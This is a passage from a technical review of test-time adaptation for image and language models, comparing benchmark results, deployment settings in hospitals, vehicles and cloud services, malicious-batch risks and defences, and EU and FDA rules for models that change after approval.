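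The length of the stream also affects which learning rate works. With batches of 64, one corruption type of ImageNet-C gives 782 updates, all 15 in a row give about 11,700, and a full CCC run gives about 117,000. A learning rate chosen for the shortest stream is applied about 150 times as often in the longest. A small bias in each update may do no visible harm over 782 updates but still ruin the model later. Short streams can provide too few updates for adaptation to help. In the tests on small devices, Tent gained nothing from 512 images or fewer.

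Repeated passes over the test data and stored source statistics are easier to recognise, because a method either uses them or does not. Losing them usually lowers accuracy without causing collapse, as with TTAC. A setting may also allow unlimited computing time, and adding a time limit alone put SHOT ahead of SAR.

| What the setting provides | Methods that rely on it | Symptom when it is missing |
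|---|---|---|
| Large batches | Batch statistics, Tent | Noisy normalisation, and near-random predictions with one image |
| Batches from one condition with many classes | Batch statistics, Tent, CoTTA, ROID | Error above the unadapted model's from the start |
| Neighbouring inputs of the same class | LAME, UniTTA's feature averaging | No gain, or a small loss |
| Equal class proportions | SHOT's diversity term | Too many predictions of rare classes |
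| Resets at known boundaries | Tent, SAR | Accuracy falls from one condition to the next |
| Repeated passes or a long queue | SHOT, TTT++ | Smaller gains and a lower rank |
| Stored source statistics | TTAC, PeTTA, FOA | Smaller gains, or the method cannot run as designed |
| A stream as long as the one used for tuning | Tent, ETA | Early gains followed by collapse, or no gain on a very short stream |

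Symptoms only partly identify the cause of a failure. A steady decline in performance could come from not resetting the model, too large a step size, or both, and a single average over the stream doesn't reveal either cause.

### One network on three streams

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, the 2026 paper that introduced ASR, ran many methods in one code base with a ResNet-50. Its results show a failed transfer between settings in more detail. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three of the paper's streams, with shuffled classes.

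| | 15 corruption types in sequence | CCC-Easy | Four types repeated 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 750,000 | about 7.5 million | 400,000 |
| Changes | Abrupt | Gradual | Abrupt |
| No adaptation | 18.01 | 33.89 | 3.08 |
| RoTTA | 29.05 | 2.28 | 17.60 |
| CoTTA | 35.51 | 17.50 | 34.39 |
| ROID | 48.58 | 49.88 | 37.96 |

When the 15 corruption types were presented in sequence, RoTTA gained 11 points over the unadapted model and CoTTA gained 17.5. On CCC-Easy, RoTTA scored almost 32 points below the unadapted model and CoTTA scored 16 below. The unadapted model did nearly twice as well on CCC-Easy as on the 15 types, so harder images cannot explain the losses.

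The corruption types alone don't explain it either. CCC-Easy combines three kinds of noise with changes in contrast. The stream in the last column contains the same four types at full severity, yet both methods did far better than the unadapted model on that stream. RoTTA also didn't need the correlated classes it was designed for, since correlating the classes in the sequence of 15 types changed its score only from 29.05 to 29.71.

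CCC-Easy is ten times as long as the sequence of 15 types, but the difference in length can't fully explain why RoTTA fails on it. RoTTA classified 2.28 per cent of the 7.5 million images correctly, which is 171,000 images. Even if all of these were among the first 750,000, its accuracy on that part would be 22.8 per cent, still well below the unadapted model's. RoTTA was therefore already failing within the first 750,000 images, a stretch as long as the sequence on which it had succeeded.

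Something else about CCC-Easy must therefore affect RoTTA, but the scores do not show what. Unlike the other two streams, CCC-Easy changes gradually, combines two corruptions in each image, and often applies them at moderate severity. These properties may also interact with RoTTA's learning rate, or with its memory, which could still hold images from an earlier mixture of corruptions.

The length of the stream alone could explain CoTTA's poor result. In Press and colleagues' tests, batch statistics reached 42.6 per cent accuracy on CCC-Easy. If CoTTA had matched that for the first 3.1 million images and then got every image wrong, its average would still be 17.5 per cent. Gradual change alone is a less likely cause, because CoTTA had performed well on gradually changing corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, although that test used a much shorter stream and a different network.

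The pattern is consistent with error accumulation, and so are RoTTA's results on the repeated corruptions. Its accuracy was 12.5 per cent on the first visit and 13.0 on the twentieth, but averaged 17.6, so it must have risen and then fallen. Separating the causes would require running the 15 corruption types for 7.5 million images, or making their changes gradual without changing the length. Reporting accuracy over time would also help, since an early collapse and a slow decline can produce the same average.

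### Methods that do well on several streams

Some rankings hold across settings. ROID did well on all three streams. Among the methods in that comparison without an added reset or similar extension, it came first or second on every benchmark, including all three levels of CCC and a set of clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches. CMF, the method with the Kalman filter, was usually close to ROID but collapsed on CCC-Hard. In Yu and colleagues' tests, EATA had the best average on corrupted images both with and without resets.

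ROID continually mixes in the source weights, so it depends less than Tent does on short streams or well-timed resets. Changing the length of the stream or how quickly conditions change therefore has little effect on it. But ROID still normalises with the current batch, and its error was 98.5 per cent in Du and colleagues' test, where classes were correlated and conditions came in blocks.

The ASR paper seems to contradict that last result. It also tested ROID on ImageNet-C with correlated classes and corruption types in sequence, and ROID scored 48.25 per cent, almost the same as with shuffled classes. But the correlation was probably much weaker in this test than in Du and colleagues' stream. ETA, which also depends on batch statistics, scored 43.63 per cent with correlated classes and 43.61 without in the ASR test, so its batches must still have contained many classes. In Du and colleagues'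 stream, runs of one class last about 20 images, so a batch of 64 would contain only a handful of classes. A good score on a mildly correlated stream is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on a strongly correlated one.

### The case for simple settings

Simple settings are still useful alongside realistic streams because they let researchers change one property at a time. Gong and colleagues could attribute Tent's failure to the order of the images because they changed nothing else. The comparison of RoTTA on CCC-Easy and on the sequence of 15 types is hard to interpret because several properties changed at once. A shuffled stream with one corruption and a reset at the end is unlike most deployments, but it tests whether an update repairs a shift at all.

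There are also too many realistic streams to test them all. Du and colleagues' 36 combinations leave out batch size and length, and adding three values of each would bring the total to 324. Du and colleagues also choose classes and conditions independently, although their generator could make one depend on the other. Alhuwaider and colleagues limit the number to four by combining shuffled or correlated classes with resets or no resets.

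Changing one property at a time also has a limit, because the effects do not simply add up. On CIFAR-100-C, RoTTA had an error of 33.5 per cent with shuffled classes and conditions in blocks. Correlating the classes raised the error to 39.0 per cent, and shuffling the conditions instead raised it to 46.5, about the same as the unadapted model's. With both changes, the error was 53.8 per cent, seven points worse than with no adaptation, although neither change alone had made RoTTA clearly worse than the unadapted model.

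## Which settings deployed systems are in

Anyone adapting a deployed model has to work out which setting the system is in before choosing a method. The setting depends mostly on how the inputs arrive and who relies on the predictions, and much less on the network. The table gives the most likely setting for six systems.

| System | Setting that fits | Assumption likeliest to break | Cost of a wrong choice |
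|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital re-reading its archive | Source-free domain adaptation | One scanner, balanced classes | Too many or too few scans flagged as diseased |
| Clinic reading one patient's image | Single-sample adaptation with a reset | One image reveals the conditions | With persistent weights, a diagnosis that depends on earlier patients |
| Vehicle camera | Continual adaptation to a correlated stream | Many classes in each batch | A missed pedestrian |
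| Phone photo application | Source-free adaptation to stored photos | Enough varied photos | Wrong tags, a drained battery |
| Wildlife camera, images collected later | Source-free adaptation for each site | Balanced classes | False records of rare species |
| Cloud service with many customers | Separate adaptation for each customer, or single-sample adaptation | Shared conditions within a batch | One customer's inputs change another's results |

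### Hospitals

Accuracy can drop sharply between hospitals. *Artificial intelligence for ophthalmic vessel segmentation* describes a model that outlines blood vessels in retinal photographs, with a Dice score of 0.83 on one dataset and 0.38 on another. The Dice score is twice the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. Fine-tuning on labelled local images would help, but *Adaptive wavelet‐VNet for single‐sample test time adaptation in medical image segmentation* notes that good labels are hard to get when scanners and protocols vary and keep changing.

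*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison on medical images. It evaluates 20 methods on seven types of image, with models trained on one collection and tested on another from different institutions. The table gives Dice scores for four of the types. The last row is the average for methods that change the image's appearance before the model processes it. These methods had the highest Dice scores on most types.

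| | Brain tumours (MRI) | Liver (CT) | Thyroid nodules (ultrasound) | Lungs (X-ray) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the source collection | 0.705 | 0.895 | 0.722 | 0.956 |
| Target images, no adaptation | 0.595 | 0.660 | 0.481 | 0.909 |
| Target images, changed appearance | 0.641 | 0.716 | 0.576 | 0.931 |

On these four types, adaptation recovered between 24 and 46 per cent of the loss. Some methods did worse than the unadapted model on particular tasks. The best method, SFDA-FSM, gained 0.118 on average over all seven types. Its largest gain was about 0.35, on ultrasound, and its average gain on the other six types was about 0.08.

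A hospital re-reading its own archive has all the scans stored and no deadline, so it can use source-free domain adaptation. The archive may still contain several domains. *Un-mixing Test-time Adaptation under Heterogeneous Data Streams* (2024) illustrates this with tissue slides from five medical centres, which look visibly different. Mixed domains are easier for a hospital to handle than for a car, because scan files normally record which machine produced them. The hospital can sort the archive by scanner and adapt to each group separately if the groups are large enough. The CT target set in Yu, Jiang and colleagues' benchmark had only 20 cases, which is very few for a method like SHOT that relies on clusters.

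A doctor seeing a patient needs an answer from one image. *A test-time clinically adaptive framework for detecting multiple fundus diseases* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents RetExpert, a model for photographs of the retina that can adapt to one image at a time and does not carry updates from one patient to the next. Of the batch sizes tested, from one to 16 images, the best was two for one direction of shift between the two datasets and one for the other. RetExpert outperformed Tent, EATA, SAR and CoTTA in both directions, although in one of them the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.054). It processed more than three images a second on a graphics card, which is fast enough for a clinic but too slow for driving.

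*Uncertainty-aware feature mapping and adaptive inference for brain tumor segmentation* also adapts to each case separately and updates only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers.

### Cameras in cars, phones and forests

A vehicle camera combines most of the difficulties. Conditions change without a clear signal, neighbouring frames look alike, and a late prediction is useless. Recomputing batch statistics nearly tripled the error in Gong and colleagues' test on driving video, so a method that normalises with the current batch is a poor choice for a car, even if it ranks first on ImageNet-C. If identical cars adapt separately and keep their updated weights, their models diverge, and the manufacturer can learn little about the others by testing one.

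A phone application can take more time to adapt. Sreeram and colleagues give the example of a photo organiser that tags pictures during a bulk upload and is still useful if the tags arrive after a brief delay. The application could adapt its model to the stored library overnight, while the phone charges, then freeze the model and use it on new pictures. However, even a large library may lack variety, since one person may have thousands of photos of the same two children. If the application collects the owner's corrections to wrong tags, it can use them as labels and no longer has to rely on entropy or pseudo-labels alone.

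Sreeram and colleagues also mention wildlife cameras, whose species classifiers have to handle conditions specific to each site. If researchers collect the memory card after a month, the whole target set is available and source-free adaptation is suitable. A camera that sends immediate alerts about poachers or rare animals has to adapt online.

Class imbalance is a serious problem for such cameras. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, nine for species and one for empty frames, and 90 per cent of the frames are empty. SHOT's diversity term, which favours equal class proportions, would push the model towards labelling most of the empty frames as animals. The false sightings would be spread over all nine species, including the rarest, for which a few errors can change a population estimate.

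### A cloud service with many customers

A service that classifies images for many customers can run more efficiently by processing their requests in one batch. If the model adapts to that batch, one customer's images can affect another's results even if nobody intends it.

In the earlier fog example, a feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in clear weather, and mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5 in fog. Suppose one customer sends a clear image and the other 63 images in the batch come from a customer in fog. The batch then has a mean of 3.03 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so the layer normalizes a reading of 5, the average for clear weather, to (5 − 3.03)/0.61, or about 3.2. In a batch of clear images, the same reading would become 0. The first customer could therefore send the same image twice and get different answers, depending on the weather in other customers' images.

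Resetting the weights after every batch does not prevent interference between customers' images, because it happens within the batch. Networks with group or layer normalisation avoid this interference, but if their weights are not reset, each customer's images still affect everyone's later results. The table shows which results one customer's input can affect under different designs.

| Design | Other results that one input can change |
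|---|---|
| Each input adapted separately, then a reset | None |
| Shared batch statistics, frozen weights | Those in the same batch |
| Shared batch statistics, reset after each batch | Those in the same batch |
| Shared persistent weights, no batch statistics | All later ones |
| Shared persistent weights and batch statistics | Those in the same batch and all later ones |
| Separate batches and weights for each customer | Only that customer's own |

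Shared weights also adapt less well to each customer. *MoETTA* (2025) measured the directions in which the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C push a model's weights. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.69 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), though one type's similarity with others could be close to zero. If 15 customers had gradients of equal length and every pair had a similarity of 0.69, a small step along their average would give each customer (1 + 14 × 0.69)/15, or 71 per cent, of the improvement from a step along its own gradient. A customer whose gradient was unrelated to the other 14 would get 1/15, or 7 per cent.

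Small customers are at particular risk because their losses have little effect on the service's average accuracy. Suppose one customer sends 95 per cent of the images and gains two points of accuracy from adaptation, while a small customer sends the rest and loses 20 points. The average still rises by 0.9 points.

Storing separate weights for each customer takes little space if the method trains only scales and shifts. A ResNet-50 has 53,120 of these, or about 0.2 megabytes at 32 bits each, so a thousand customers would need roughly 200 megabytes. Finding enough images per customer is harder. If 32 customers contribute equally to a batch of 64, each has two images, too few for reliable statistics. *Discover Your Neighbors* (2024) tested batches that mixed several conditions. On CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, the accuracy of most methods fell sharply with smaller batches and stabilised only above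 64 images. Batches from a single customer would probably be more uniform and might need fewer images, but the test did not cover such batches.

A service could instead group inputs by their apparent conditions. *Un-mixing Test-time Adaptation under Heterogeneous Data Streams* separates a mixed batch by the images' frequency content and adapts to each group, and *MoETTA* gives the network several alternative sets of normalisation parameters. Both can reduce the conflict between adapting to fog and adapting to clear weather. Neither isolates customers, since two customers in fog may still share a group. Each request comes from a known account, so a service can separate customers exactly and then group inputs by condition within an account that has many cameras.

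In some shared systems, one company's data does not affect another's results. Sreeram and colleagues describe a shop's surveillance system that processes several dozen video streams together. If all the cameras belong to that shop, interference between the streams can lower accuracy only for the shop itself.

### Malicious inputs

Interference becomes a security problem when a customer causes it on purpose. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small share of malicious images in a batch could make an adapting model mislabel other people's unaltered images. Freezing the weights does not prevent this if the model still uses statistics from the shared batch, because the attack can work through those statistics alone. A frozen model that handles each image separately is not vulnerable to this attack. Wu and colleagues left single-sample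 methods out of their tests because those methods also predict each image independently.

The main experiments in earlier work assumed an attacker, such as an insider, who knows the current weights and can read the other images in the batch. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) consider this unrealistic for a cloud service, where customers cannot see each other's requests and the weights keep changing. They assumed that the attacker knows only the original model and the requests the attacker sends. Adaptation methods were more robust under these conditions than earlier work had suggested. But the researchers also designed an attack for these conditions that was more effective than earlier ones, so a realistic attacker can still do harm.

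Some existing safeguards against error accumulation also help here. Su, Li and colleagues recommend confidence thresholds, altered copies of each image, averaged weights and random restoration of weights, most of which CoTTA or EATA already use. Wu and colleagues suggest mixing the stored training statistics into the batch statistics, which limits the influence of any one image. *MedBN* (2024) uses medians to make the batch statistics harder to distort, and mostly considers an attacker who also knows the defence.

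These measures reduce one customer's influence on another. Giving each customer separate batches and weights removes it, as long as an attacker cannot get into someone else's account.

### Vision-language and language models

The questions that define a setting also apply to models that adapt something other than their weights. Xiao and Snoek count the prompt as one of five things a method can adapt. They expect methods that leave the model unchanged to suit large models better.

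Test-time prompt tuning applies MEMO's idea to a model like CLIP, but the gradient step changes only the vectors that represent the text prompt. The method restores the original prompt after each prediction, so this is single-sample adaptation with an episodic reset. KFF also trains prompts but stores them for later batches, so the term "prompt tuning" does not identify the setting.

Other methods keep a cache of features from earlier images, with their pseudo-labels. Suppose CLIP gives a new image a score of 0.45 for "bicycle" and 0.55 for "motorbike", and the cache contains three similar images labelled "bicycle" and one labelled "motorbike". If each match adds 0.1, the scores become 0.75 and 0.65, and the prediction changes to "bicycle". The method has persistent state even though its weights stay fixed. A wrong pseudo-label in the cache can cause later errors, predictions depend on the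 order of the images, and one customer's images can affect another's predictions if they share a cache.

Language models use another kind of cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't process the same text twice. Reusing these results should leave the answer unchanged, so it isn't adaptation.

A language model can also update its weights for one task or document. A common way to do this is a low-rank adapter, which leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

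W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. With B of size 4,096 by 16 and A of size 16 by 4,096, the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many. The system restores the model after the task by removing BA.

Such updates resemble single-sample adaptation, but the training signal can be much stronger. A task may come with a few solved examples, whose answers serve as labels. A long document has no labels, but the model can train on it by predicting each next word. This was the model's original training task, so unlike rotation prediction, it needs no special preparation. A document of 10,000 words also provides about 10,000 such predictions, much as a street scene contains many pixels to classify.

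In their survey, Niu and colleagues count a model's prompts, adapters and external memory as parts of its state, along with its weights. They separate changes to this state from *test-time scaling*, in which a model spends more computation on an answer, for example by searching or sampling repeatedly, and typically keeps nothing afterwards. By this definition, an assistant that saves notes about its user has persistent state even if its weights are frozen. A false note can affect every later conversation until somebody deletes it. Knowing whether a system's weights are frozen is therefore no longer enough to tell whether its past inputs affect its present answers.

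### Rules for models that change after approval

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. If a system continues to learn in use, changes to it and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the first assessment must have covered the changes.

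A provider of an adaptive model can specify in advance which parameters will change, by which rule and within what limits, but not what the weights will be after a year. The Act's wording covers changes in performance as well as changes to the system, so describing the algorithm alone is probably not enough. The provider would also need evidence that performance stays within stated limits on the streams the system is likely to process. This is hard to show, because in tests on long streams, several methods that looked stable over 750,000 images failed when run on 7.5 million.

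The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which aims to simplify how the rules take effect. Providers therefore need to work from the amended text. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle-approval law.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers apply for approval of future changes along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts: the intended modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current version, from August 2025, keeps these parts. A manufacturer that follows its approved plan can make the changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan probably requires one. The recommendations are not binding, though a 2022 law provides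 for such plans.

The 2024 text explicitly covers changes that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning", but it recommends limiting a plan to a few specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate, with acceptance criteria set in advance. This suits a model that the manufacturer retrains twice a year. Tent, however, produces 782 sets of weights during one corruption type of ImageNet-C, and without labels nobody can check whether each set meets an accuracy criterion. A plan for such a method would have to validate the updating procedure as a whole and specify what happens when a warning sign appears.

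FDA also recommends that the labelling describe the changes made, the device's current performance and how users will learn of updates, for instance through a version history. It is not obvious how to number the versions of a device that changes with every batch.

### What resets and persistence mean for an audit

If a model returns to its source weights after every input, its prediction depends only on that input, the source weights, the method and any random choices. Someone who stores these can reproduce a disputed result years later. A tester can also run the complete procedure on an independent set of labelled cases and treat each case as a separate trial, as with a frozen model.

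With persistent weights, the prediction also depends on every earlier input and their order. To reproduce it, an auditor has to replay the whole stream or load a saved copy of the weights. Saving a copy after every batch of 64 frames from a camera that records 30 frames a second produces 40,500 copies a day. For a ResNet-50, a day's copies take up about 8.6 gigabytes if only the scales and shifts change, and about 4 terabytes if all 25.6 million weights change. CoTTA would need twice the larger amount because it keeps a student and a teacher. Methods that use batch statistics also require a record of those statistics or of the other images in the batch.

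A model that keeps adapting is also harder to validate, because an early mistake can affect thousands of later predictions. A test on 10,000 images in one order is therefore a single trial of how the model behaves over a stream. A fair test would need many streams, each as long as the intended deployment. Published results may not make clear which kind of system they describe. Yu, Jiang and colleagues report that medical studies disagree on whether a method may accumulate statistics from one sample to the next.

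A third option is to adapt offline, freeze the result and test it before use. *Artificial intelligence for ophthalmic vessel segmentation* recommends comparing a locked source model, an adaptation procedure specified in advance, and a model trained with target labels, all on an independent set of patients from the target hospital. Testing requires some labels, though far fewer than training. Freezing the model gives the hospital a version it can document, and return to if a later one fails. This is probably more useful to a hospital than the extra accuracy continuous updates might bring.

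RetExpert discards its updates after each patient, but Jiang and colleagues still say that controlling parameters during testing to limit regulatory risks and irreproducible results is an open problem.

### What is documented about use in production

There is very little public evidence that products adapt their weights to unlabelled inputs while making predictions. The medical studies above used stored images. RetExpert's tests included patients from Hong Kong, mainland China and Vietnam, but the tests were retrospective, so its predictions did not guide the patients' care. Danilowski and colleagues ran adaptation methods on real small computers, using benchmark images. Sreeram and colleagues give a photo organiser and a wildlife camera as examples of possible uses. None of these papers covers a product in routine use.

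The familiar alternatives to test-time adaptation are frozen models and periodic retraining. Niu and colleagues describe the traditional practice as training a model, freezing it and then deploying it. They also don't count systems that save deployment data for a later round of training as test-time adaptation, because the model in use does not improve until someone replaces it. Recommendation and advertising systems often update their weights continuously, but they learn from clicks and purchases, which serve as labels.

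The FDA reports that most of the applications with change control plans that it has reviewed were for devices that use machine learning, which shows that manufacturers want to update their models. This does not show how many of those updates happen automatically, or whether any rely on unlabelled inputs alone. Companies may also use test-time adaptation without publishing anything about it, so a lack of published evidence does not mean that nobody does.

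### Questions for choosing a setting

1. Can the predictions wait until a large set of inputs is in storage? If so, adapt to the whole set, test the result on some labelled cases and freeze it.
2. If they cannot wait, do several customers or patients share the model? Give each one separate batches and weights, or adapt to each input alone and reset.
3. Do inputs that arrive close together share the same conditions? If they don't, there is little reason to keep an update.
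4. Do they also share a class or a scene? Then avoid statistics computed from the current batch alone.
5. Does a reliable signal, such as a change of scanner, mark a change in conditions? If it does, reset there or switch to weights saved for the new conditions. Otherwise, use a method that has stayed accurate on streams as long as the planned deployment.
6. Will somebody have to reproduce or defend a past prediction? If so, use resets or fixed versions, unless saving every state is practical.
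7. Does the adapted model beat the frozen one on labelled inputs from the real stream, in their real order and at their real speed? If it does not, keep the frozen model.
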